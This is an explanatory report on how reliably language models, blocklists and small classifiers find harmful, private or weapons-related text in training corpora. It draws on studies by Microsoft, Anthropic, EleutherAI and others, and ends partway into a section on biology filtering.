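# Using large language models to find sensitive or unethical text in training data: how reliable they are and how they fail

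## What a training-data audit looks for, and how a language model carries one out

A large language model learns to produce text by training on a very large collection of documents, called its training corpus. Most of that text comes from the open web. Developers often start from Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped pages, and add books, scientific papers and computer code. The English version of one much-studied corpus, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), holds 365 million documents. Newer corpora are many times larger, and nobody reads corpora of this size in full before a model trains on them.

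A training-data audit is the process of searching a corpus for unwanted text, deciding what to flag and checking those decisions. The software used for searching now includes large language models, which can apply a written rule to a page instead of looking for particular words. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) uses the phrase differently, to mean finding out whether a given book or medical record was in a model's training data. In this report, the auditor already has the corpus and wants to know what is in it.

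### Why the contents of a corpus matter

A model's abilities depend closely on its training data. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) filtered a web corpus down to material that an American child would meet by the end of fifth grade, then trained a mid-sized model on the remaining 88 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). When asked about Schrödinger's cat, the model answered that it is "a cat with two faces". It solved fewer than half as many eighth-grade mathematics problems as a matching model trained on unfiltered text, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. A larger model did no better on that material, and further training helped only modestly.

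Developers can use an audit to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on dangerous biology from a corpus and obtained models that lacked the knowledge and were slow to relearn it. Audits can also help protect privacy, since a model can memorise a passage containing a phone number and repeat it to a stranger. What a corpus says about AI systems may also shape how a model trained on it behaves, as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues.

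### What audits look for

Personal information is the most familiar target. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes current practice at one developer, where automated filters remove or redact personal data the model does not need, and other filters remove sexual content. Names and numbers are easy to detect. It is harder to detect a post that identifies a neighbour and discloses her illness without giving her surname.

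Hate and abuse, sexual material and encouragement of self-harm are harder to audit for, because much valuable writing discusses them. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, therefore separate "topical" pages, such as clinical guidelines on eating disorders, from "toxic" ones, such as a forum that promotes anorexia. Removing every page about eating disorders would discard the guidelines along with the forum.

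Dual-use text has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause serious harm. A paper on how a virus spreads between mammals is a typical case. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes a search engine for the training data of the open model Apertus. The paper includes a search for chemical warfare agents listed in a laboratory history of the subject.

An audit also looks for text that developers gathered, or that someone else published, without consent. The wording of a page rarely shows whether its owner consented. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a European project whose developers tried to keep copyrighted work out of their corpus. They first excluded whole websites of newspapers and publishers, then looked for editorial markers in the remaining pages and used a classifier to help give each record a risk score.

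It is hard to find out how most developers filter their training data. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports and sorted the filtering strategies into eight kinds. The reports for a further group of models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no strategy.

### Blocklists, and what one of them did to C4

The oldest tool is the blocklist, a list of words or phrases that software uses to flag any document containing one of them. Running it takes almost no computation. The C4 dataset excludes every page that contained even one entry from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Programmers first compiled that list for a different purpose, to keep a search engine from suggesting rude completions.

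*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version that had skipped this step. The list had removed about 30 million documents, which made up 8% of the total but held 21% of the tokens. The average removed page was therefore more than three times as long as the average page kept. This is to be expected when a rule removes a page for a single word, since a longer page is more likely to contain one.

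Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a sample of 50 removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and "gay", the researchers judged 22% and 36% respectively to be neither offensive nor sexual. The sample is small, and most of the pages in it were offensive or sexual, but error rates this high for pages mentioning one group of people make the filter a poor one.

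In their best-known result, the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English, with dialect estimated by software. The software was trained on tweets, so it may class some casual, profane web pages as African American English, which would widen the gap. Even so, the gap is nearly sevenfold, and later work is consistent with it. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that African American Language is still often underrepresented and misrepresented in open corpora. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined web sentences flagged by at least one of four filters. The C4 list accounted for 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people.

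Word matching fails in two directions, and a pair of invented passages shows both. The first is harmless:

> Thursday's parents' evening is about sex education. A nurse will explain what pupils learn about safe sex, and what to say to a child who has come across porn. Leaflets on porn and consent are free at the door.

"Sex" and "porn" are both on the list, so this notice scores four hits and goes. The second has none:

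> Marta, the nurse in the blue house by the ferry, has stopped taking the tablets the hospital gave her after the baby came. Her husband is offshore until the 20th and she never locks the back door.

A blocklist would leave this text in the corpus because it contains no obscenity, surname or telephone number, yet any reader could learn from it where to find a woman who is unwell and alone. Dodge and colleagues made the same point about hateful and lewd writing, which can rely on innuendo, and they advised against using blocklists to filter web corpora. Mendu and colleagues later judged about 2% of the C4 pages they sampled to be toxic, even though C4 had been filtered with a blocklist.

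Blocklists are still used, and *Getting Your Indices in a Row* applies several, including the C4 list, to the Apertus data. They make most sense where missing something is worse than flagging too much. *Alignment Pretraining* used a list meant to catch all 230 of its labelled examples of text about hostile machines while removing less than a tenth of the corpus. Because those examples guided the list's design, catching all of them gives limited assurance about the rest of the web.

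### From labelled examples to a written policy

A small classifier is a model that takes little compute to run. Developers train it on labelled examples and then use it to score every document in a corpus. It can respond to combinations of words, so it can in principle tell a clinic's leaflet from an advertisement. But, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, the classifier has to infer the rules from what the flagged examples have in common. Developers have to retrain it when the rules change. The inference can also go wrong in odd ways. For example, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues found that a toxicity classifier used on a well-known open corpus flagged a sentence about scraping a wart to examine it.

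A model judge is a large language model that receives a written policy and is asked whether a document breaks it. One case in the same study favours this approach. Human annotators wanted an advertisement for webcam performers removed. Two word lists and two classifiers missed it, but all three safety models in the comparison flagged it.

Marta's neighbour can serve to show how a judge works. Suppose the auditor uses gpt-oss-safeguard, a freely downloadable model that OpenAI built for moderating online content under whatever policy the user supplies. (NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) also accepts a custom policy.)

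The auditor first writes the policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends four parts: an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and does not break the rule, and short examples of borderline cases. For a training-data audit, the rule might forbid text that discloses the health or movements of an identifiable private person. A newspaper report on a minister's surgery could be a permitted example. The guide advises against words like "usually" and suggests a length of 400 to 600 tokens, though the model can process much longer policies. Including several policies in one request slightly reduces accuracy.

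A program then puts the policy in the prompt's slot for standing instructions and the forum post in the slot for the user's message. Before answering, the model generates reasoning that it keeps separate from the answer. For this post, it might reason that a first name, an occupation and a house by the ferry together point to one woman, and that the tablets are health information. It might add that the date reveals when she is alone and that nothing suggests she agreed to any of this.

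The model then gives its verdict in a format the auditor has fixed in advance. This can be a single digit, 1 for a violation and 0 for none, or a short record with the number of the broken rule, a confidence level and a one-sentence explanation. OpenAI says in its guide that asking for the explanation catches subtleties that a digit alone misses, but gives no figures for this.

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how close the case was, so auditors often want a score as well. One way to get a score is to have the model award points. The prompt used to build the FineWeb-Edu corpus, printed in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), had a model award up to five points for educational value, one for each criterion met. An auditor can write a similar scale for harm. Another way is to use the probabilities the model computes for each possible next token, which *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (2026) notes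 takes no extra computation. If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.93, the score is 0.93.

The last element is the threshold, the score above which the auditor flags a document. With a threshold of 0.8, the post about Marta is flagged because it scored 0.93, and the auditor can delete it, redact it or pass it to a person. The share of such posts that deserve the flag is not necessarily 93 in 100, and the auditor can establish it only by comparing the model's scores with human decisions.

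Nor is the judge always the better tool. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Measuring the errors

To score an auditor of any kind, one needs reference labels, which are verdicts, usually human, that count as correct for the purpose. Imagine 1,000 documents of which people have decided that 20 deserve a flag. The prevalence is then 2%. A model judge goes through the same documents with these results:

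| | Deserves a flag | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Judge passes it | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of documents deserving a flag that receive one, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable documents that the judge wrongly flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision, the share of flagged documents that deserve the flag, is only 16 of 65, or about 25%, even though the other two figures look respectable.

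There are 49 times as many acceptable documents as bad ones, so even a small error rate on the acceptable documents produces more wrong flags than correct ones. In a set of 1,000 documents where 200 deserve a flag, the same judge would flag 160 of those and 40 acceptable ones, for a precision of 80%. Precision measured on a test set with many harmful examples therefore overstates the judge's precision on ordinary web text. Raising the threshold usually improves precision, but it lowers recall or leaves it unchanged.

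Another measure is how often the judge and the people agree. In the example they agree on 947 of 1,000 documents, but a judge that flagged nothing would agree with the people on 980. Scores such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for this by measuring agreement beyond what chance would produce. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that flagged nothing gets a kappa of 0, and the judge in the table gets about 0.36.

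People also disagree with each other. The two annotators who worked for Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues gave the same answer on 85% of 500 sentences, with a kappa of only 0.46. The researchers had picked many of the sentences because the filters and safety models disagreed on them, so people would probably agree more often on ordinary text.

### Distillation and cascades

Having a judge model reason about every page of a whole corpus is too expensive. Li and colleagues estimated that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu with one of Google's cheaper models would cost about $46 million. Online platforms face the same problem with users' posts, according to a survey by Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*. Auditors have two ways to avoid this expense, which they often combine.

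The first is label distillation. A language model labels a sample of the data, developers train a small classifier to reproduce those labels, and the classifier scores the rest. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) used a model to label about 120,000 Portuguese pages for educational value, because an existing classifier had been trained only on English.

A classifier trained on scores from a language model judge can inherit the judge's mistakes. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested three such classifiers. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, instructed to keep the information the same. At the usual threshold, this moved roughly 5% to 7% of pages from rejection to acceptance, depending on the classifier. They then had people rate 100 pages by the original judge's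 criteria. The human scores were 0.77 points lower on average, on a scale of 0 to 5, so part of the error came from the judge. These were pages on which rewriting had changed the score most, so the gap on typical pages may be smaller. A harm classifier that had learned style in this way might pass abuse written in the tone of an encyclopedia.

The second is a cascade, a series of filters in which one that uses little compute selects the documents for one that uses more. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only what they flag to its reasoning model. O'Brien and colleagues put a blocklist before a classifier, and the blocklist alone cleared more than 90% of the documents.

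This saving comes with lower recall. If the first filter passes on 95% of the harmful documents and the judge catches 80% of those, the cascade catches 76% overall. The judge cannot correct the first filter's misses, because those documents never reach it. Early filters therefore need high recall, even if that means many false alarms.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes how Yandex, the Russian search company, met this problem while selecting useful factual pages. Its engineers had a large model label several hundred thousand documents, then trained two classifiers on the labels, one sixteen times the size of the other. The two did about equally well on the usual measures but ranked documents differently. The pages that the larger one rated highly brought the most consistent gains in training, which suggests that the smaller one had been discarding good material. Running the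 larger classifier on the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. Yandex instead built a cascade in which the larger classifier examines only about 5% of the corpus. The cascade uses less than a tenth of the computation and keeps about 95% of the relevant documents. In a search for harmful text, the 5% it misses would be harmful pages that stay in the corpus.

Li and colleagues' cascade ran a very light classifier before one that needed fifty times as much computation. They set it to exclude anything too advanced for fifth grade, and accepted losing suitable text as a result. On a test collection of school texts, it let through none of the advanced passages but discarded about 65% of the suitable ones.

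## Microsoft's audit of three web corpora with GPT-4o

Mendu and four colleagues at Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort three million web pages by harm, taking one million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer corpus of filtered web text. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and an auditor today would pick a stronger one, so the error rates below are specific to that model and the team's prompt. The audit is still unusually informative because the team tested GPT-4o against human experts, then used its labels to train a small classifier and to estimate how much of each corpus is harmful. Readers can therefore trace how the mistakes found in the test affect the results.

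### Safe, topical and toxic pages

Most earlier moderation tools score single sentences and give a yes-or-no answer. The Microsoft team wanted to judge whole pages. Its policy labels a page toxic if it promotes or enables a harm, topical if it only discusses one, and safe otherwise. The judge applies these labels under five headings, and a page can carry labels under more than one.

| Harm | Example of a topical page | Example of a toxic page |
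|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | A history of riots in the United States | An endorsement of terrorism |
| Ideological harm | An article on why some people believe the Earth is flat | Health disinformation |
| Sexual content | Advice on how pornography affects relationships | Graphic sexual exploitation |
| Illegal activities | An introduction to ethical hacking | A guide to buying drugs on the dark web |
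| Self-inflicted harm | Resources for recovering from addiction | Instructions for vomiting quickly and quietly |

Ideological harm is the most loosely defined of the five categories. It covers conspiracy theories, false medical claims and political radicalisation, and one of the team's toxic examples is a Reddit thread whose title opens with an abusive question about conservatives. Many developers would keep that thread, so even a judge that applied the policy perfectly would remove pages they want. The team tested only English text and notes that the policy does not account for what particular cultures find offensive.

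### A test set that GPT-4o helped to choose

A random sample would have made a poor test because, if about 4% of web pages are toxic, 500 random pages would contain only about 20 toxic ones, spread over five kinds of harm. The team therefore first gave GPT-4o a deliberately broad prompt to pick out any page with even a remote connection to one of the harms. GPT-4o selected about 50,000 pages from a million random Common Crawl pages.

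Mendu and colleagues report that the first, broad prompt had 100% recall on about 200 pages, which they had found by typing queries about each topic into search engines. This is weak evidence because search engines return pages that are plainly about the query, while an auditor is most likely to miss pages that are not plainly about anything harmful. The audit's later figures also suggest that the broad prompt missed some harmful pages. The final prompt, which should be stricter, labelled 4.1% of a million Common Crawl pages toxic and 3.4% topical. Unless many pages carried both labels, that is more than the 5% that the broad prompt had kept.

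The team built a test set of 491 pages by sampling the 50,000 candidates topic by topic, so that every harm was represented, and adding some unrelated pages. Two in-house experts, each with more than five years' experience of judging such material, labelled every page independently. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, which is respectable for a judgement about intent. For comparison, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, had their annotators of hateful tweets practise until they reached 0.7. Where the two Microsoft experts disagreed, they discussed the page and refined the guidelines.

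The experts' labels are probably the most solid part of the audit. The choice of pages is weaker, because GPT-4o made the first selection of the pages it was then tested on. If it fails to recognise some kind of harmful page at all, such pages had little chance of entering the test set, so the score doesn't count those misses. Recall is probably lower on the open web than on these 491 pages.

### How the final prompt scored

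The final prompt explains the difference between discussing a harm and promoting it, gives a few worked examples and asks GPT-4o to reason before it answers. The team revised the wording repeatedly. Its paper mentions a separate development set for these revisions, but also describes them as a way to improve performance on the test set. If the test pages did influence the wording, the scores overstate how well the prompt works.

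| Harm | Toxic labels in the test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 43 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Ideological harm | 50 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Sexual content | 41 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Illegal activities | 21 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 12 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Toxic under any heading | 167 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

On the same test, the Perspective API, a widely used commercial service for scoring toxic language, had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.51. A language model judging text against a written policy had higher precision and recall, although some of the test covered content that Perspective wasn't designed to detect, since its developers trained it mainly on hate, sexual content and bias.

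The results vary much more by type of harm. GPT-4o detected sexual content well but missed about four in ten toxic pages in both the hate and violence category and the ideological harm category. The figures for self-inflicted harm are based on 12 toxic pages, so a single page changes recall by about eight percentage points.

The overall recall of 0.79 is higher than the recall for most of the separate harms, and higher than the average of those five figures, which is 0.70 when weighted by the number of toxic labels. The likely reason is that GPT-4o often correctly labelled a page toxic but chose the wrong harm, such as ideological harm instead of hate. These errors matter to anyone measuring how much hate a corpus contains, but not to a developer who deletes every toxic page.

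Mendu and colleagues trace the weak scores for hate and violence to what they call reporting pages, which relay hateful words or a violent incident without endorsing them. For example, a local newspaper might quote a councillor who called asylum seekers vermin, and then quote three people who condemn him. The page contains an insult, a target and a speaker who means it, and is acceptable only because the newspaper doesn't endorse what he said. An LLM judge told not to flag news reports may also miss a site that presents its own hatred as news, which would help to explain the low recall.

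Linguists call this the difference between using words and mentioning them, and language models have had trouble with it for years. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) found that the models it tested confused the two in 12% to 16% of hate-speech cases on average. One of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo, flagged 11% of counterspeech (writing that quotes hate in order to answer it) as hateful. The models wrongly flagged counterspeech more often on texts where they had also mistaken mention for use. One of the harmless tweets that classifiers in *HateDay* scored as most hateful was a question about whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans".

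### The same prompt on other models

The team also gave its prompt to three other models.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| "R1 - LLaMa 32B" | 0.50 | 0.03 |

The paper uses that name for the last entry, which is presumably a smaller model trained on the output of R1, a reasoning model by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found about five of the 167 toxic pages. Google's Gemini 2 Flash did best of the three, but only about as well as the Perspective API. An auditor who used the same prompt with Gemini instead of GPT-4o would have lost nearly all of the prompt's gains.

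Mendu and colleagues expected the prompt to work less well on other models, because they had tuned it on GPT-4o. In tuning, the developer runs the prompt, looks at what the model got wrong and adds a sentence or an example to fix it, so the additions correct the errors of one model. Suppose GPT-4o at first flagged too many news reports, and the team added a firm instruction to leave neutral discussion alone. The same instruction would make a model that already flags too little flag even less. The scores are consistent with this explanation, since recall dropped sharply on the other models while precision fell much less.

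They could also have more ordinary explanations. Gemma 2 27B is a smaller model and may simply be worse at judging intent. A recall of 0.03 is so low that a technical fault, such as answers in a format the team's software could not read, is at least as plausible as bad judgement. To distinguish these explanations, the team would have needed to tune a separate prompt for each model and compare the best results, which it did not report doing.

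Work on other tasks gives the tuning explanation some support. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) optimised a prompt for each of several models on a test of logical inference between sentences, then swapped the prompts between models. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average relative to each model's ordinary performance, and the paper gives the same reason, that a prompt that fixes one model's failures does not generally fix another's. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which the best prompt templates did not carry over even between models of the same family.

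Moving a prompt to another model can also improve results. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) made the same kind of swap on chess puzzles, and 31 of 49 pairings improved while 16 got worse. A borrowed prompt raised the share of puzzles DeepSeek V4 Pro solved from 14.5% to 17.6%. So a tuned prompt can contain general advice as well as fixes for one model. None of these experiments concerned harmful text, and none produced a fall as steep as Gemma's, but they show that the effect of moving a prompt is hard to predict. An auditor who changes the model, even by upgrading it, doesn't know the new error rates. The 0.87 and 0.79 don't show how well a 2026 model would do with the same prompt.

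### HarmFormer, a classifier that learned from the prompt

To cover whole corpora, the team trained a small classifier called HarmFormer, with 149 million parameters, on GPT-4o's labels. They used about 258,000 of the three million labelled pages, leaving out most of the safe ones. HarmFormer processes up to 1,024 tokens at a time and assigns one of the three labels for each of the five harms.

On test pages held back from training, HarmFormer reached a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81. GPT-4o, rather than people, produced the reference labels for this test, so the scores measure only how well HarmFormer imitates GPT-4o and can't show whether it is more accurate.

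A test like this scores a classifier on whether it agrees with the model that taught it, even where that model was wrong. If GPT-4o wrongly labelled the newspaper's report on the councillor toxic, the test marks HarmFormer correct for repeating the mistake and wrong for labelling the report non-toxic, as a human expert would.

For self-inflicted harm, HarmFormer had a precision of 0.88 against GPT-4o's labels, but GPT-4o's precision against the human experts was only 0.59, measured on very few pages. For hate and violence, HarmFormer did not match even GPT-4o's labels well, with a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.44. Most of its false positives were reporting pages, and Mendu and colleagues attribute this partly to GPT-4o's prompt, which also handled such pages poorly. If GPT-4o labels these pages inconsistently, a small model trained on its labels has no consistent rule to learn.

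The team compared HarmFormer with human verdicts once, on a public collection of 1,680 short texts that OpenAI had assembled to test moderation tools. GPT-4o with the prompt had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.91. HarmFormer had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.84, so more than a third of its flags were wrong. These figures may not hold for a corpus, because the texts are sentences rather than web pages and OpenAI's definitions differ somewhat from Microsoft's, but they are still better evidence about HarmFormer than the 0.88.

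The prompt's errors also affect the team's reported finding that 26.7% of language model continuations were harmful. To get this figure, the team gave several language models the openings of 10,376 web snippets to continue, then used the prompt to label the continuations. One example labelled toxic in the published version is a patient's praise for a doctor who lacked the "I know everything" attitude and took time to explain things.

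### What GPT-4o flagged in the three corpora

The table gives the share of each million pages that GPT-4o labelled toxic, by harm, and the total it labelled topical.

| | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
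| **All toxic pages** | **4.1%** | **2.1%** | **3.9%** |
| **All topical pages** | **3.4%** | **6.8%** | **10.6%** |

The five harms add up to slightly more than the toxic total in each column because some pages were toxic under two headings. C4's share of sexual pages is less than a quarter of Common Crawl's, as expected given its blocklist. But its share of hateful pages is no lower, and its share of pages on illegal activities is nearly as high. FineWeb's developers also filtered their corpus, but GPT-4o flagged almost as large a share of it as of the raw Common Crawl data.

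FineWeb and C4 also have a far larger share of topical pages than Common Crawl. Mendu and colleagues attribute this to the quality filters, which discard shopping sites and so leave proportionally more news, health and law. The difference also affects the toxic figures, because GPT-4o is known to label some topical pages toxic. Some of the FineWeb pages it labels toxic may therefore be good journalism. If it wrongly labels one page toxic for every ten it correctly labels topical, about 1.1 percentage points of FineWeb's 3.9% would be mistakes, compared with 0.3 points of Common Crawl's 4.1%.

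With a million pages from each corpus, sampling error changes these percentages by only a few hundredths of a point. The main uncertainty is whether GPT-4o labeled the pages correctly. The table shows the percentage of pages GPT-4o flagged, and the team did not correct for labeling errors to estimate the true percentage.

### Why a precision of 0.87 cannot be carried over to a corpus

A developer who reads that the prompt has a precision of 0.87 might expect 87 of every 100 pages it removes from C4 to be toxic. The test set gives no grounds for that. If no test page carries two toxic labels, 167 of the 491 pages are toxic, or 34%. The published precision and recall then imply roughly these counts:

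| | Toxic | Not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flags it | 132 | 20 | 152 |
| GPT-4o passes it | 35 | 304 | 339 |
| Total | 167 | 324 | 491 |

The false positive rate is 20 out of 324, or about 6%. (If some pages do carry two toxic labels, there are fewer toxic pages and the rate is a little lower.)

If GPT-4o had the same error rates on 10,000 ordinary web pages, 3% of them toxic, it would find 79% of the 300 toxic pages (237) and wrongly flag 6% of the 9,700 others (about 600). Precision would drop to about 28%, only because toxic pages are rarer.

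This calculation can't be right for C4 either. A judge with those error rates would flag more than 8% of the pages, but GPT-4o flagged only 2.1%. Even if every flag were a mistake, the false positive rate would be just over 2%. The judge must have a far lower false positive rate on ordinary pages than on the test pages. The rates differ because the team filled the test with difficult cases, including more than 200 topical labels for pages about subjects such as terrorism, drugs and suicide, while most web pages are things like recipes, hotel listings and football results, which are hard to mistake for incitement.

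The precision of the Microsoft prompt on C4 depends heavily on how often GPT-4o wrongly flags acceptable pages. About 95% of its flags are correct if it wrongly flags 0.1% of the acceptable pages, but only about 29% are correct if it wrongly flags 1.5% of them. Both rates are compatible with everything the team published, so the precision will remain unknown until people check a sample of the pages GPT-4o flagged in C4.

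*HateDay* measured how large this gap can be for hate speech detection, using random tweets from a single day in 2022 that people had labelled. It scored detection models by average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. The models averaged 87.2% on test cases written to probe known difficulties, 40% on the datasets that academics usually use and 9.4% on the random tweets. The low score on random tweets had several causes, including the rarity of hate speech and the large amount of ordinary swearing, which the models misclassified as hate. *NaijaHate* (2024) found a similar pattern on Nigerian Twitter, with an average precision of 34%. Only 0.16% of posts there were hateful, compared with about 31% in English hate-speech datasets.

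The newer GPT-5.1 still has this problem. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) tested it on a larger sample from the same day, in which 0.29% of tweets were hateful. It reached high recall only when its precision was very low. Tweets are shorter than web pages and come with less context, so web pages may well be easier to judge.

In the same experiment, the best conventional classifiers were poor at deciding which tweets were hateful but quite good at ranking them. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that scored highest. A human reviewer who starts with the highest-scoring tweets therefore has far less to read, though many of them will be false alarms.

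## Two filters for weapons knowledge: Anthropic, and EleutherAI with the UK AI Security Institute

An audit's mistakes matter because they affect what a model later learns from the remaining text. In August 2025 two teams published filters meant to keep weapons knowledge out of training data. Both trained language models from scratch on the filtered text, so readers can compare a filter's test scores with its effect on a model. In Anthropic's case, the method with the best test score did not help.

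Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. O'Brien and colleagues, who came mainly from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, worked only on biology. Both teams tested their models with WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that borders on weapons work but is harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

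### Anthropic's candidates

Existing methods for removing knowledge after training often leave some of it behind or damage other abilities, which is why Anthropic tried to remove the text first. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared these ways of scoring a document:

| Method | How it scores a document | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|
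| Model judge | Compares the document with a written policy | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Applies what it learned from labelled harmful and harmless text | A small language model |
| Holdout loss | Compares how well two models predict the text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| FastText | Weighs words and word pairs, using labelled examples | A tiny classifier |
| Named entities | Measures how densely listed names occur | String matching |

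Holdout loss compares how well two language models predict a document. A language model assigns a probability to each word of a text, and the probabilities are higher when the text resembles material in the model's training data or prompt. The team made a second model that specialised in harmful material, either by fine-tuning it on such documents or by putting some in its prompt. If the specialised model predicts a new document much better than the ordinary one does, the document probably resembles the harmful material.

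The methods need very different amounts of computation. FastText needs orders of magnitude less than the small language model, which is much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that later ones have long since surpassed, needs far more computation than the small language model.

### A test made of synthetic documents

The team had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so it generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless half by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. A version of the same model without the usual training to refuse wrote the harmful half by answering questions from WMDP.

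Chen and colleagues scored the methods by F1, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. It is high only when both are high. In the earlier example of 1,000 documents, the judge had a recall of 80% and a precision of about 25%, so its F1 was 0.38. Like precision, F1 depends on prevalence. If 200 of the 1,000 documents deserved a flag, the same judge would have an F1 of 0.80.

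The Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge had the highest F1 score, 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. The team left the named-entity list out of this comparison because the list was meant to catch only some kinds of harm.

The judge scored 0.96 on a task that was easier than sorting the web. Every test document was an answer to an exam question, and versions of one model wrote them all. The judge had to distinguish answers about weapons from answers about ordinary science. A web corpus also contains newspaper reports of chemical attacks, soldiers' memoirs, factory safety leaflets, patents and badly scanned journal articles. A judge can score very well on the test without being able to classify these reliably.

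### The best judge makes the filter worse

Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team used the fine-tuned classifier for the full scan. The team then tried also flagging documents by their named entities and, separately, using the Sonnet judge as a second step after the classifier.

To compare the filters, the team trained pairs of models, one on unfiltered text and the other on filtered text. It drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models were trained on the same number of documents.

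The named entities brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the documents that contained them. Filtering with the classifier alone lowered the model's score on weapons questions, but adding the judge as a second step meant that filtering slightly raised the score instead. An auditor relying only on the synthetic test would have added the judge.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the methods ranked differently on real training documents than on synthetic ones because the two kinds of text differ. They also suspect that harm in this field is too nuanced to define in a simple prompt, while a fine-tuned classifier can learn what counts as harmful from labelled examples. The second explanation fits OpenAI's experience that classifiers trained on many good labels can outperform a judge model given a policy.

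Neither explanation identifies which documents the judge got wrong. In a cascade, the judge can only release documents that the classifier has flagged. It may have released dry technical papers and confirmed the flags on lurid pages with little technical content, in which case the filter would have removed plenty of text but not much knowledge. This is a guess that could be checked by reading the released documents. The slight rise in the score may be noise.

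The harmful test documents were Claude's answers to questions from WMDP, the same benchmark used to evaluate the trained models. The judge, another copy of Claude, could recognise these answers, but filtering training data with it did not help keep the same knowledge out of a model. Synthetic test documents can therefore mislead about how well a filter will work, even when they cover exactly the right subject.

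### What Anthropic's chosen filter achieved

The team chose to use only the fine-tuned classifier. At a threshold of 0.939, filtering lowered accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% (±0.4 points) to 30.8% (±0.4 points). Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above guessing and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. Filtering at this threshold did not significantly reduce performance on general knowledge, science, code, prose or mathematics, although the mathematics results were noisy. More aggressive filtering most reduced performance on ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to weapons knowledge.

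The effect is real but small, and it was measured on a medium-sized model that knew little about the subject to begin with, so it is hard to say how the filter would affect a model that knows far more.

Chen and colleagues also read samples of the flagged documents and found that they contained the kind of information the filter was meant to remove. This check measures only precision, so estimating how many harmful documents the classifier missed requires reading a sample of unflagged text.

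### A blocklist written by a language model

O'Brien and colleagues had labelled documents, which Anthropic lacked. These were collected for WMDP and consisted of 24,453 papers on sensitive topics in biology, including those used to write the WMDP questions, and 66,360 papers on general biology. The team aimed to remove text that resembled the first group and keep text that resembled the second.

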